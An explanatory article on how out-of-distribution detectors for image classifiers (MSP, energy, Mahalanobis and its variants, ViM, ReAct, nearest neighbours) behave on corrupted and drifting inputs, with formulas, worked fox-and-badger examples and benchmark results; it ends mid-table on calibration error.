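# How out-of-distribution detectors built on training-set statistics perform on corrupted and drifting inputs

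## Out-of-distribution detection and input corruption

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a wildlife camera's classifier trained only on photographs of foxes, deer and wild boar will give one of those three labels to a badger or a parked car. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier, scores how unfamiliar each input looks and flags those whose score passes a threshold. The system can then call in a person, switch to a cautious default or discard the input.

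Many detectors score an input by comparing it with statistics of the training data. Engineers compute these statistics once, before deployment, and conditions then change, for example when fog comes down, a lens gets dirty or a hospital replaces its scanner. If the training data includes foxes but not badgers, a fox in fog may be as far from the stored statistics as a badger in sunshine. Experiments can measure how often detectors confuse the two, but the results depend heavily on the test setup.

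The obvious alternative is to use the classifier's own confidence, but this is unreliable. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart, so a cat-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane if it shares a trait that separates cats from dogs.

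### Unfamiliar classes and unfamiliar conditions

The badger is an example of semantic shift because its class was absent from training, so no label the classifier can give is right. The fox in fog is an example of covariate shift because the picture looks different but "fox" is still the correct label. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) define both shifts formally in *ImageNet-OOD*. For an image $x$ with label $y$, covariate shift means that $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Semantic shift means that the new labels do not overlap with the training labels.

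An input is known if it comes from a class the model learned, whether clean or degraded, and novel otherwise. Corruption is covariate shift that degrades the input, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Drift is a change over time in the inputs a deployed system receives, and it can bring new classes, new conditions or both.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large comparison of detectors, that a detector should not flag the foggy fox image. A person sorting dogs from cars would not mark a blurry dog as unknown, and a system that refuses to label it wastes any ability the classifier has to recognize blurry dogs. Other researchers want the detector to catch the classifier's mistakes, whatever their cause, so it should flag the fox only if the classifier gets it wrong. In some systems, such as medical scanners, the degraded image may itself be a fault that someone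 needs to know about.

### Features, logits and training statistics

An image classifier works in layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. The numbers entering the last layer, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, are the input's features. The last layer combines them into one raw score per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The trained network that supplies features or logits to a detector is called its backbone.

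The logits are computed from the features, so they lack any information the features leave out. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and a detector using Mahalanobis distance (distance from a stored mean, in units of the training data's spread in each direction) did barely better than chance. The overlap occurred even on clean images because training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats.

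A detector that reads features compares them with statistics from its training set. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists feature means, covariances (how the features vary together) and principal subspaces (the few directions in which they vary most). Other detectors store the features of individual training images, or the levels at which they clip unusually large values.

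An output-based score is computed from the logits alone and stores no training-set statistics, such as a mean. It still depends partly on the training conditions, because someone has to choose its threshold. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) choose the threshold on known data so that a high fraction of known inputs pass. If known inputs later change in appearance, a threshold chosen on clean ones can be wrong for them, even though the score uses no stored mean.

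*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 21 detectors. Seven mainly use the classifier's outputs, four use its last features, seven combine the two, and three use earlier layers or gradients. All 21 were run on 56 copies of one network design, each trained with a different recipe, and no detector was best throughout. A result from one backbone may therefore not carry over to another, even on uncorrupted images.

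### Three scores from the logits

Write $f_1, \dots, f_K$ for the logits of a classifier with $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, is the largest of these:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) is treated as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The method can still work despite the classifier's 91% confidence on noise, because a detector only needs familiar inputs to score higher than unfamiliar ones. When a real digit and a noise image were paired at random, the same classifier gave the digit the higher MSP in about nine pairs out of ten.

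MSP runs into trouble when many classes look alike. Faced with an ordinary dog, a classifier that distinguishes dozens of breeds may spread its probability over several of them, and the top one ends up low although nothing about the dog is unfamiliar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore skip the softmax and use the largest logit itself:

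$$\mathrm{MaxLogit}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

Liu and colleagues instead pool all the logits into an energy, which tends to be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. In its simplest form, without the adjustable temperature they allow for, it is:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Suppose a classifier produces the logits 10, 2 and 1 for one photograph and 5, −3 and −4 for another. Both photographs get an MSP of 0.9995, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, which are the same. But their largest logits are 10 and 5, and their energies are about −10 and −5. Liu and colleagues show a similar real pair from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A known image and a novel one, a photographed house number, had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

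### AUROC, FPR95 and the number of alarms

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is one of two measures that appear in nearly every experiment on these detectors. It is the chance that a random novel input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random known one. Guessing gives 50%, perfect separation gives 100%, and anything below 50% means that the detector tends to score known inputs as more unfamiliar than novel ones. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold.

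Unlike AUROC, FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is measured at a fixed threshold. When the threshold lets 95% of known inputs pass, FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that also pass, so lower is better. *In or Out?* (2023), a paper on flaws in detector evaluations, defines both metrics this way, with known inputs as the positives. Zhang and colleagues count novel inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones. AUROC is the same under either convention.

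FPR95 and AUROC don't always improve together. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on their CIFAR-10 classifier, the average FPR95 over six novel datasets fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, while AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On photographs of textures, FPR95 improved but AUROC got worse. The choice of novel data matters even more. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), the lowest FPR95 among 21 detectors on a strong image network was 1.2% on pictures of plants and 65.0% on a deliberately hard set of 655 images.

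Neither figure measures how many alarms a person will have to check. Suppose a network of wildlife cameras takes a million pictures a day, of which 1,000 show novel animals. At a threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures, the detector catches 600 of the novel ones, so its FPR95 is 40%. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the 999,000 known pictures, or 49,950. The total is 50,550 alarms a day, of which 1.2% are real.

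The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out for rare events of any kind, gives precision, the share of alarms that are real:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)a}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are novel, $t$ the share of novel inputs caught, and $a$ the share of known inputs flagged. In the camera example these are 0.001, 0.6 and 0.05. Catching all 1,000 novel animals would raise precision only to 2.0%, because false alarms would still far outnumber them. A stricter threshold that flagged 0.1% of known inputs and caught only 300 novel ones would produce 1,299 alarms, of which 23% would be real. Accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

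*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) measured the performance of detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were synthetic, nearly nine in ten alerts from its combined detector would be false, while a single detector with far fewer false positives would be right in more than half of its alerts. The paper advises operators to set thresholds using their own base rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) likewise asks researchers to discuss false positives relative to the base rate, so that readers can see the workload they create.

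Corruption affects this calculation by changing $a$. The 5% value holds only while known inputs resemble those used to choose the threshold. If fog raised $a$ to 30%, the same cameras would send 299,700 false alarms a day with no change in the animals passing by.

### Three ways to test on corrupted inputs

Published tests of how detectors handle fog differ in which images have fog added and which images the detector should flag.

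Some evaluations test whether a detector can flag corrupted inputs among clean, known ones. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports AUROC this way for CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially degraded CIFAR-10 images. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) count both altered images and unseen classes as OOD. The detectors they tested separated both from clean known images well, but scores for the different kinds of OOD input overlapped so heavily that a high score gave little indication of the cause. They also prove that, under mild conditions, quite different sources of data can produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so no rule based only on the score can tell them apart. For object detection, *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) argues that signals from the logits mainly reflect unfamiliar objects and are a poor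 guide to image quality.

Other tests corrupt the known inputs, leave the novel ones clean, and require the detector to flag only the novel ones. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) introduced this approach in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objecting that earlier work either left out covariate-shifted images or treated them as OOD. In one of their benchmarks, a model is trained on chest X-rays from a single source, and X-rays from other hospitals count as known. OpenOOD v1.5 applies the idea to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It adds corrupted pictures from the ImageNet-C benchmark, pictures in other styles and newly collected photographs to the clean known ones.

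On the harder novel images, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% even though it stores no training statistics, so stale statistics cannot fully explain such losses. The classifier's accuracy on known images also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%.

A third group of tests corrupts both known and novel inputs, and the detector should again flag only the novel ones. Lee and colleagues apply 15 types of corruption to both, at the highest of five severities, because weather that covers a familiar object also covers an unfamiliar one beside it. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) also changes the appearance of both, because full-spectrum tests do not account for differences in appearance between known and novel images. The main tests by Lee and colleagues use equal numbers of known and novel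 inputs, far from the one in a thousand in the camera example.

Two imaginary detectors show how far the verdicts can diverge. One responds only to image quality, and the other only to the class of the object. Their AUROCs would be:

| Test | Inputs that should pass | Inputs to flag | Responds only to quality | Responds only to class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption is the target | Clean known | Corrupted known | 100% | 50% |
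| Only known inputs corrupted | Corrupted known | Clean novel | 0% | 100% |
| Both corrupted | Corrupted known | Equally corrupted novel | 50% | 100% |

Real detectors respond to both new classes and image corruption, in proportions that vary with the backbone and the corruption, so a detector can pass one test and fail another. A detector that reacts strongly to blur will do well in a paper that counts blurred images as OOD. On a camera meant to report new species, the same detector will send operators many false alarms about familiar animals, such as foxes, if the lens slips out of focus.

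## The Mahalanobis detector and other scores built from stored features

The Mahalanobis detector, the best-known detector built on training statistics, measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of each known class. Lee et al. (2018) introduced it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It needs no retraining and works with any classifier whose features are accessible. Most later detectors in this family either adjust its formula or try to avoid its assumptions about the shape of the data.

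### One mean per class and one shared covariance

Setting up the detector takes one pass through the training set. Write $z$ for the features of an input. For each class $c$, the engineer averages the features of its $N_c$ training images:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$$

The next step is to measure how the features of all $N$ training images scatter around their own class means, and to store the result as a single covariance matrix:

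$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries measure how pairs of features vary together. All classes share one matrix, estimated from their pooled data, because a single class may have too few images for a reliable estimate of its own.

For a new input, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

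$$M(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

A high score marks the input as unfamiliar. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides each squared deviation by the variance of the training data in the same direction. To see this, take the principal directions of the covariance matrix, which are perpendicular to each other. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, and $a_i$ is the input's deviation from the class mean along it, the squared distance is

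$$\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

A deviation of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the Mahalanobis score in a direction with variance 1, but 9 in a direction with variance 0.01. The score is therefore most sensitive to directions in which clean training images vary little, and a corruption that moves features along one of them can change it greatly.

The formula assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud around the class mean, and that all the clouds have the same shape (the same covariance $\Sigma$). Lee and colleagues defend this assumption by linking it to the softmax function. Under the assumption, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The log density of each class contains the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, which is the same for every class and cancels when the classes are compared. The remaining terms are linear in $z$, like a logit. Lee and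 colleagues conclude that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow the class-conditional Gaussian distribution".

The argument is weaker than it looks because other arrangements of features can also produce softmax probabilities. In the same paper, assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, in Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as the softmax classifier on three datasets. But $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ cancels when comparing distances to the class means as well. An OOD detector needs that term because it grows as an input moves away from all the classes.

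The first results were still strong. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and photographs of house numbers as the novel data, MSP caught 32.5% of the novel images at a threshold that passed 95% of known ones. The plain Mahalanobis distance caught 54.5%, and two additions raised this to 96.4%. One changes each input slightly to lower its distance before scoring it, and the other adds up distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation data. Müller and Hein (2025) observe in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers have since settled on using only the last layer of features, so the 96.4% reported in 2018 is for a more elaborate detector than the one in most later comparisons.

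### Subtracting the distance to all classes

The plain distance does poorly on near-novel inputs, which resemble the known classes. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) investigated why. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, used CIFAR-10 as the novel data, and split the score by principal direction. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, novel images had clearly larger distances than known ones. In the remaining directions the distances were about the same for both groups, but they contributed so much to the total that they obscured the difference. The plain distance had an AUROC of 75.0%.

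Their remedy is to store one more mean, $\mu_0$, and one more covariance, $\Sigma_0$, both computed from the whole training set without regard to class. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

$$R(z) = \min_c\left[(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\right] - (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

In a direction where the classes do not differ, the class and overall statistics nearly agree, so the two terms cancel. AUROC on the same task rose to 81.1%. In a simulation where known and novel data differed in only one direction, AUROC rose from 83.1% to 100%.

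How much the correction helps depends on the backbone. For one network that classified DNA sequences, it raised AUROC from 53.1% to 69.0%. The plain distance had reached 66.2% earlier in that network's training, when test accuracy was 82.2%, but it got worse as accuracy rose to 85.7%. On a large pretrained image model that Ren and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4%, slightly higher than the relative distance's 93.1%. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also found the plain distance weak on near-novel images, and improved it by adjusting the covariance dynamically.

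### Nearest neighbours, ViM and ReAct

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) dropped the Gaussian assumption altogether in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They had run a standard test of normality on a network's features, and every class failed it. Their detector stores the features of every training image, each scaled to length one. It scales a new input in the same way and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest stored vector, $\tilde z_{(k)}$:

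$$r_k(z) = \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} - \tilde z_{(k)} \right\rVert$$

The nearest-neighbour detector used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100. On a CIFAR-10 network its average FPR95 was 29.2%, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance, but the results varied widely between datasets. Mahalanobis missed only 9.2% of house numbers, where nearest neighbours missed 28.0%, but it missed 83.5% of the scenes in the Places collection, where nearest neighbours missed 47.8%. Stored examples can represent a feature distribution of any shape, but they still come from clean images. If fog shifts the features of every fox image away from the stored fox features, the nearest-neighbour distances grow too.

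Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) combine features and logits in *ViM* (virtual-logit matching). They first shift the origin of the feature space so that the logits have no constant term. From the training features they then find the principal subspace, the few directions that hold most of the variation. The part of a new input's features that sticks out of this subspace is its residual, and its length $\rho(z)$ is one sign of novelty. A stored constant $\alpha$ brings the residual to the scale of the logits. It is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length. The scaled residual then serves as the logit of an imaginary extra class, and the score is that class's softmax probability:

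$$\mathrm{ViM}(z) = \frac{e^{\alpha\rho(z)}}{e^{\alpha\rho(z)}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k}}$$

Ranking inputs by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by $\alpha\rho(z)+E(x)$, the scaled residual plus the energy. On a large ImageNet network, ViM's average AUROC over four novel datasets was 90.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best alternative. The residual lies in the directions where training images vary least, so, like the Mahalanobis detector, it is sensitive to small shifts in those directions.

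*ReAct*, by Sun, Guo and Li (2021), stores much less. They noticed that novel images often push a few features to unusually high values, which inflates the logits and makes the classifier overconfident. ReAct caps every feature at a fixed level $c$, recomputes the logits and takes the energy:

$$\bar z_j = \min(z_j,\,c)$$

They set $c$ at the 90th percentile of the feature values on known data, after testing seven percentiles with random-noise images in place of novel ones. On an ImageNet network, capping values at this level cut the average FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4% and lowered classification accuracy by 1.3 points. Capping at the 65th percentile instead raised FPR95 to 74.6%. On their network, the 90th percentile was 1.0 and the 65th was 0.5. If a change in conditions doubled every feature value, a stored level of 1.0 would therefore cap 35% of the values instead of 10%.

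The detectors differ enormously in how much they store. The last column assumes ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and 2,048 features per image.

| Detector | Training statistics | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Class means, shared covariance | About 6 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus an overall mean and covariance | About 10 million |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of every training image | About 2.6 billion |
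| ViM | Principal subspace, scaling constant | Up to about 4 million |
| ReAct | Capping level | 1 |

### How a small shift reverses the order

Suppose the wildlife camera's classifier has only two features. The stored mean for foxes is (4, 0), the variances are 1 and 0.01, and the features are uncorrelated. If the features of clean fox images are Gaussian with exactly these statistics, 95% of clean foxes score below 5.99, and the operator sets the threshold there.

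A clean fox has features (4.5, 0.05) and a clean badger has (1, −0.3). Their scores are

$$\frac{0.5^2}{1}+\frac{0.05^2}{0.01}=0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(-3)^2}{1}+\frac{(-0.3)^2}{0.01}=18$$

The fox passes and the detector flags the badger. Now fog adds 0.4 to the second feature of both animals, so that the fox moves to (4.5, 0.45) and the badger to (1, 0.1):

$$\frac{0.5^2}{1}+\frac{0.45^2}{0.01}=20.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(-3)^2}{1}+\frac{0.1^2}{0.01}=10$$

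The detector now flags both animals and ranks the fox as more unfamiliar than the badger. A score computed from only the first feature would be 0.25 for the fox and 9 for the badger, as it was before the fog.

Lighter fog would also cause errors. The fox's score crosses the threshold at a shift of 0.19, which is less than two standard deviations of the second feature, and the fox scores higher than the badger once the shift passes 0.25. The direction of the shift also matters. In this example, the fog moves the badger towards the stored mean. A shift of −0.4 would give scores of 12.5 for the fox and 58 for the badger, which is the right order, but the fox would still trigger a false alarm.

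We can run the other detectors on the same four points by giving the classifier a second, equally common class. This class, deer, has its mean at (−4, 0) and the same variances as foxes. The two logits are the first feature and its negative. In every row, a higher score means a more unfamiliar input. The ViM row uses the scaled residual plus the energy.

| Score | Clean fox | Clean badger | Foggy fox | Foggy badger |
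|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.5 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | −0.9 | 8.9 | −0.9 | 8.9 |
| ViM | −2.0 | 13.9 | 18.1 | 3.9 |
| Energy | −4.5 | −1.1 | −4.5 | −1.1 |

ViM also reverses the order, because its residual here is the size of the second feature. The relative distance is unaffected because foxes and deer have the same mean and spread on that feature, so the fog adds the same amount to both terms. Energy is unaffected because the logits don't depend on the second feature.

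Unlike the shift in the example, real corruptions usually also move features on which the classes differ and features that feed the logits, which helps explain why even MSP did worse in the full-spectrum test of OpenOOD v1.5. The example shows only that a shift can make a detector based on stored training statistics fail without changing the information that separates known inputs from novel ones.

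### Better estimates of the clean data

One defence of the Mahalanobis detector is that its failures come from badly estimated statistics, and there is good evidence for this on clean images. Müller and Hein compared two accurate ImageNet classifiers, both transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across them. On NINCO, a set of novel images cleaned to exclude ImageNet's classes, the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with a ViT (vision transformer), although SwinV2-B was the better classifier.

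They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class were Gaussian in hundreds of dimensions, the lengths of its feature vectors would cluster tightly around

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. In SwinV2-B the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. The assumption of a shared covariance fitted badly too. The mean squared relative difference between a class's variance and the shared one was 0.26 in SwinV2-B and 0.05 in the ViT.

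As a result, the score depended partly on the length of the feature vector. When Müller and Hein changed only the length of SwinV2-B's feature vectors for the novel images, the detector caught every image with the length doubled and missed every one with it halved. It even classified a vector of zeros as familiar, although no class had its mean at zero.

The remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length, $z/\lVert z\rVert$, before computing the means, the covariance and the scores. This reduced the mismatch in SwinV2-B's variances from 0.26 to 0.12. Across 44 ImageNet models and five sets of novel photographs, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, with a 15-point improvement on SwinV2-B. All the models improved except a ResNet-50 and two ViTs whose feature lengths already varied little. *MahaVar* (2026) starts from the normalised distances and finds further information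 in how much closer an input is to its nearest class than to the others, which the smallest distance alone does not capture.

All of these known images were clean. Müller and Hein also tested 17 kinds of synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours, as novel inputs that the detector should flag. On three models, normalising let it catch types it had missed. This experiment does not measure what happens when noise covers a known object, which the detector should pass.

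Normalising could help or hurt with corrupted inputs. If blur only shrank every feature by the same factor, dividing by the length would undo the change. In the fox example, normalising hurts. The foggy fox at (4.5, 0.45) and the foggy badger at (1, 0.1) lie in the same direction from the origin, so both become (0.995, 0.0995). No detector that uses only normalised features, including the nearest-neighbour one, could tell them apart. Such an exact match is unlikely with hundreds of features, but the example shows that length can carry useful information.

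The example also shows a limit of the defence. The stored mean and variances were exactly right for clean foxes, so poor estimation cannot have caused the false alarm. More training images or a better-fitting formula would describe clean foxes more accurately, but the features of foggy foxes would still lie away from those of clean ones.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A second defence of the Mahalanobis detector is that its poor results are due to the backbone. The detector has often done badly on older image classifiers such as ResNet-50, which are convolutional networks that slide small filters across the picture. Sun, Guo and Li measured an average AUROC of only 55.5% on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with 85.0% on textures but about 42%, worse than guessing, on two sets of scenes. They suggested that having 1,000 classes makes the Gaussian estimate less workable.

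Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared detectors across backbones in *CORE*. They also proposed a detector of their own, which splits the features into a part along the predicted class's weight vector and a remainder $z_\perp$. It stores the average direction of this remainder for each class, $\mu_\perp^{(c)}$. For an input whose predicted class is $\hat y$, it adds the cosine between the input's remainder and the stored direction to the negative energy, after putting both on a common scale:

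$$S(z) = \frac{-E(x)-m_E}{s_E}+\frac{\cos\!\left(z_\perp,\mu_\perp^{(\hat y)}\right)-m_R}{s_R}$$

The constants $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each part on training data. A low total marks an input as novel. The table gives average AUROC over eight standard sets of novel images, with ImageNet as the known data. ViT-B/16 and Swin-B are transformers. Every detector that needed training statistics computed them from about 1% of the training images, except in the row marked "all training images".

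| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| ReAct | 86.2% | 81.8% | 86.7% |
| ViM | 82.4% | 77.4% | 89.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 63.6% | 77.2% | 87.9% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 82.5% | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.0% | 44.8% | 83.6% |
| Nearest neighbours, all training images | 79.5% | 77.8% | 85.9% |
| CORE | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% |

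The plain Mahalanobis score differs by 24 points between ResNet-50 and Swin-B, while the energy score differs by 2. Normalising shrinks the Mahalanobis gap to 7 points, mostly by improving the result on ResNet-50. The nearest-neighbour result on ViT-B/16 is largely due to the small sample of stored training images. It was worse than chance with 1% of the training images, fell further to 37.0% with 10%, and reached 77.8% with all of them. Comparing published figures for this detector therefore requires checking how many examples it stored.

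Network type alone does not explain the gap. In the 44-model comparison by Müller and Hein, the plain Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 25.0% on ConvNeXtV2-B, a modern convolutional network pretrained on a larger image collection before ImageNet. Its FPR95 was 52.4% on DeiT3-S16, a transformer trained only on ImageNet, and 49.5% and 95.5% on two ResNet-50 models trained with different recipes.

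ReAct is just as sensitive to the training recipe. Its FPR95 was 31.4% on the ResNet-50 in the original paper and 99.4% on one of Müller and Hein's ResNet-50s, though the two papers also used different novel datasets.

### What the shape of the features predicts

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) looked for properties of the training features that would predict success, in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*. They settled on two. One is local intrinsic dimensionality, $m$, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data spreads around a typical point. They estimate it for each point from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to its $k=50$ nearest neighbours and average the results:

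$$m(z) = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

The other is the slope $s$ of a line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means the variance falls off quickly from one principal direction to the next. Across backbones, a low product $m\lvert s\rvert$ went with a low FPR95. Janiak and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.85 in their conference slides. An engineer can compute both quantities from known data alone, before any novel input arrives.

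They then made normalising adjustable. Instead of dividing features by their length, they divide by a power of it:

$$\phi_\beta(z)=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. The method chooses $\beta$ for a given backbone by computing $m\lvert s\rvert$ for values of $\beta$ from −2 to 2 and picking the most pronounced turning point of the curve. Over 12 transformer backbones and five novel datasets, the average FPR95 was 37.2% without normalising, 36.0% with $\beta=1$ and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$.

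These gains are much smaller than the 7.6 points that Müller and Hein report, probably because the backbones differ. The 12 backbones here include neither the Swin models, which gained 8 to 17 points from normalising, nor the ResNet-50 that gained 51. Full normalising raised FPR95 by about three points on two of the ViTs and lowered it by almost six on one backbone pretrained on images with captions. Even with the chosen $\beta$, the detector missed an average of 57.8% of near-novel images and 20.2% of more distant ones.

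In another experiment relevant to small shifts, Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score from only some of the principal directions. With one pretrained ViT, the detector worked best when it relied mainly on the directions with the smallest variance, whereas in Ren and colleagues' CIFAR experiment those directions had mostly obscured the result. Discarding them therefore won't always make the detector more robust, because on some backbones they contain much of the evidence that an input is novel.

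This study used clean ImageNet photographs throughout, and its authors list the restriction to ImageNet and image models among its limitations. But one of its formulas shows what a corruption has to do to mislead the detector. If $\delta$ is an input's deviation from the nearest class mean and $p_i$ is the share of its squared length that lies along principal direction $i$, the score is a product of two factors:

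$$M(z)=\lVert\delta\rVert^2\cdot\sum_i\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

The first factor is the squared length of the deviation, and the second depends on whether the deviation points along wide or narrow directions. For the fox, fog less than doubles the squared length, from 0.25 to 0.45, but multiplies the second factor by 23. The badger's squared length stays at about 9, while its second factor falls by almost half.

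A backbone would avoid this kind of reversal if its features hardly moved along the narrow directions when the weather changed. Checking this requires corrupted images, because $m$ and $s$ describe only the clean ones. The 2026 tests by Lee and colleagues suggest that such backbones are uncommon, since detectors that rely on training statistics, which they take to include Mahalanobis, ViM and nearest neighbours, fell to an AUROC of around 50% on corrupted ImageNet images.

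## Robustness to corrupted images since 2019

The corrupted images in many detector tests come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for classifiers introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). Later work on the same images showed that classifiers also store averages from training, and that these averages, like a detector's, no longer match the inputs when the images are corrupted.

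### ImageNet-C and its error measure

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation images: three types of noise, four types of blur, four that imitate weather or lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital ones (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each is applied at five severities, giving 75 corrupted versions of every image. The classifier must be trained on other data, because networks trained on one kind of blur or noise often fail on another. Four more corruptions are available for tuning.

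Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a classifier's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet therefore has an mCE of 100, and lower is better. A ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet scored 76.7.

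Most of this improvement came from higher accuracy on clean images. AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of clean images and 88.6% of those with Gaussian noise. ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9% and about 71%. Noise therefore added 45 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and 47 to ResNet-50's. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from both the numerator and denominator. On this measure ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet.

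Larger networks did better, with a ResNeXt-101 reaching an mCE of 62.2. Cleaning up the images first with a standard denoising algorithm worsened ResNet-50's mCE to 82.1, probably because the algorithm removed fine detail from images that had no noise in them.

### Confidence on corrupted images

A classifier that makes more mistakes in fog is less dangerous if its confidence falls too. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether it does. They sorted predictions into bins $B_b$ by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

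$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

For example, a bin with 80% average confidence and 60% accuracy has a gap of 20 percentage points. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 corruptions at five severities. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the calibration error across these 80 conditions.

| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
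|---|---|---|---|---|
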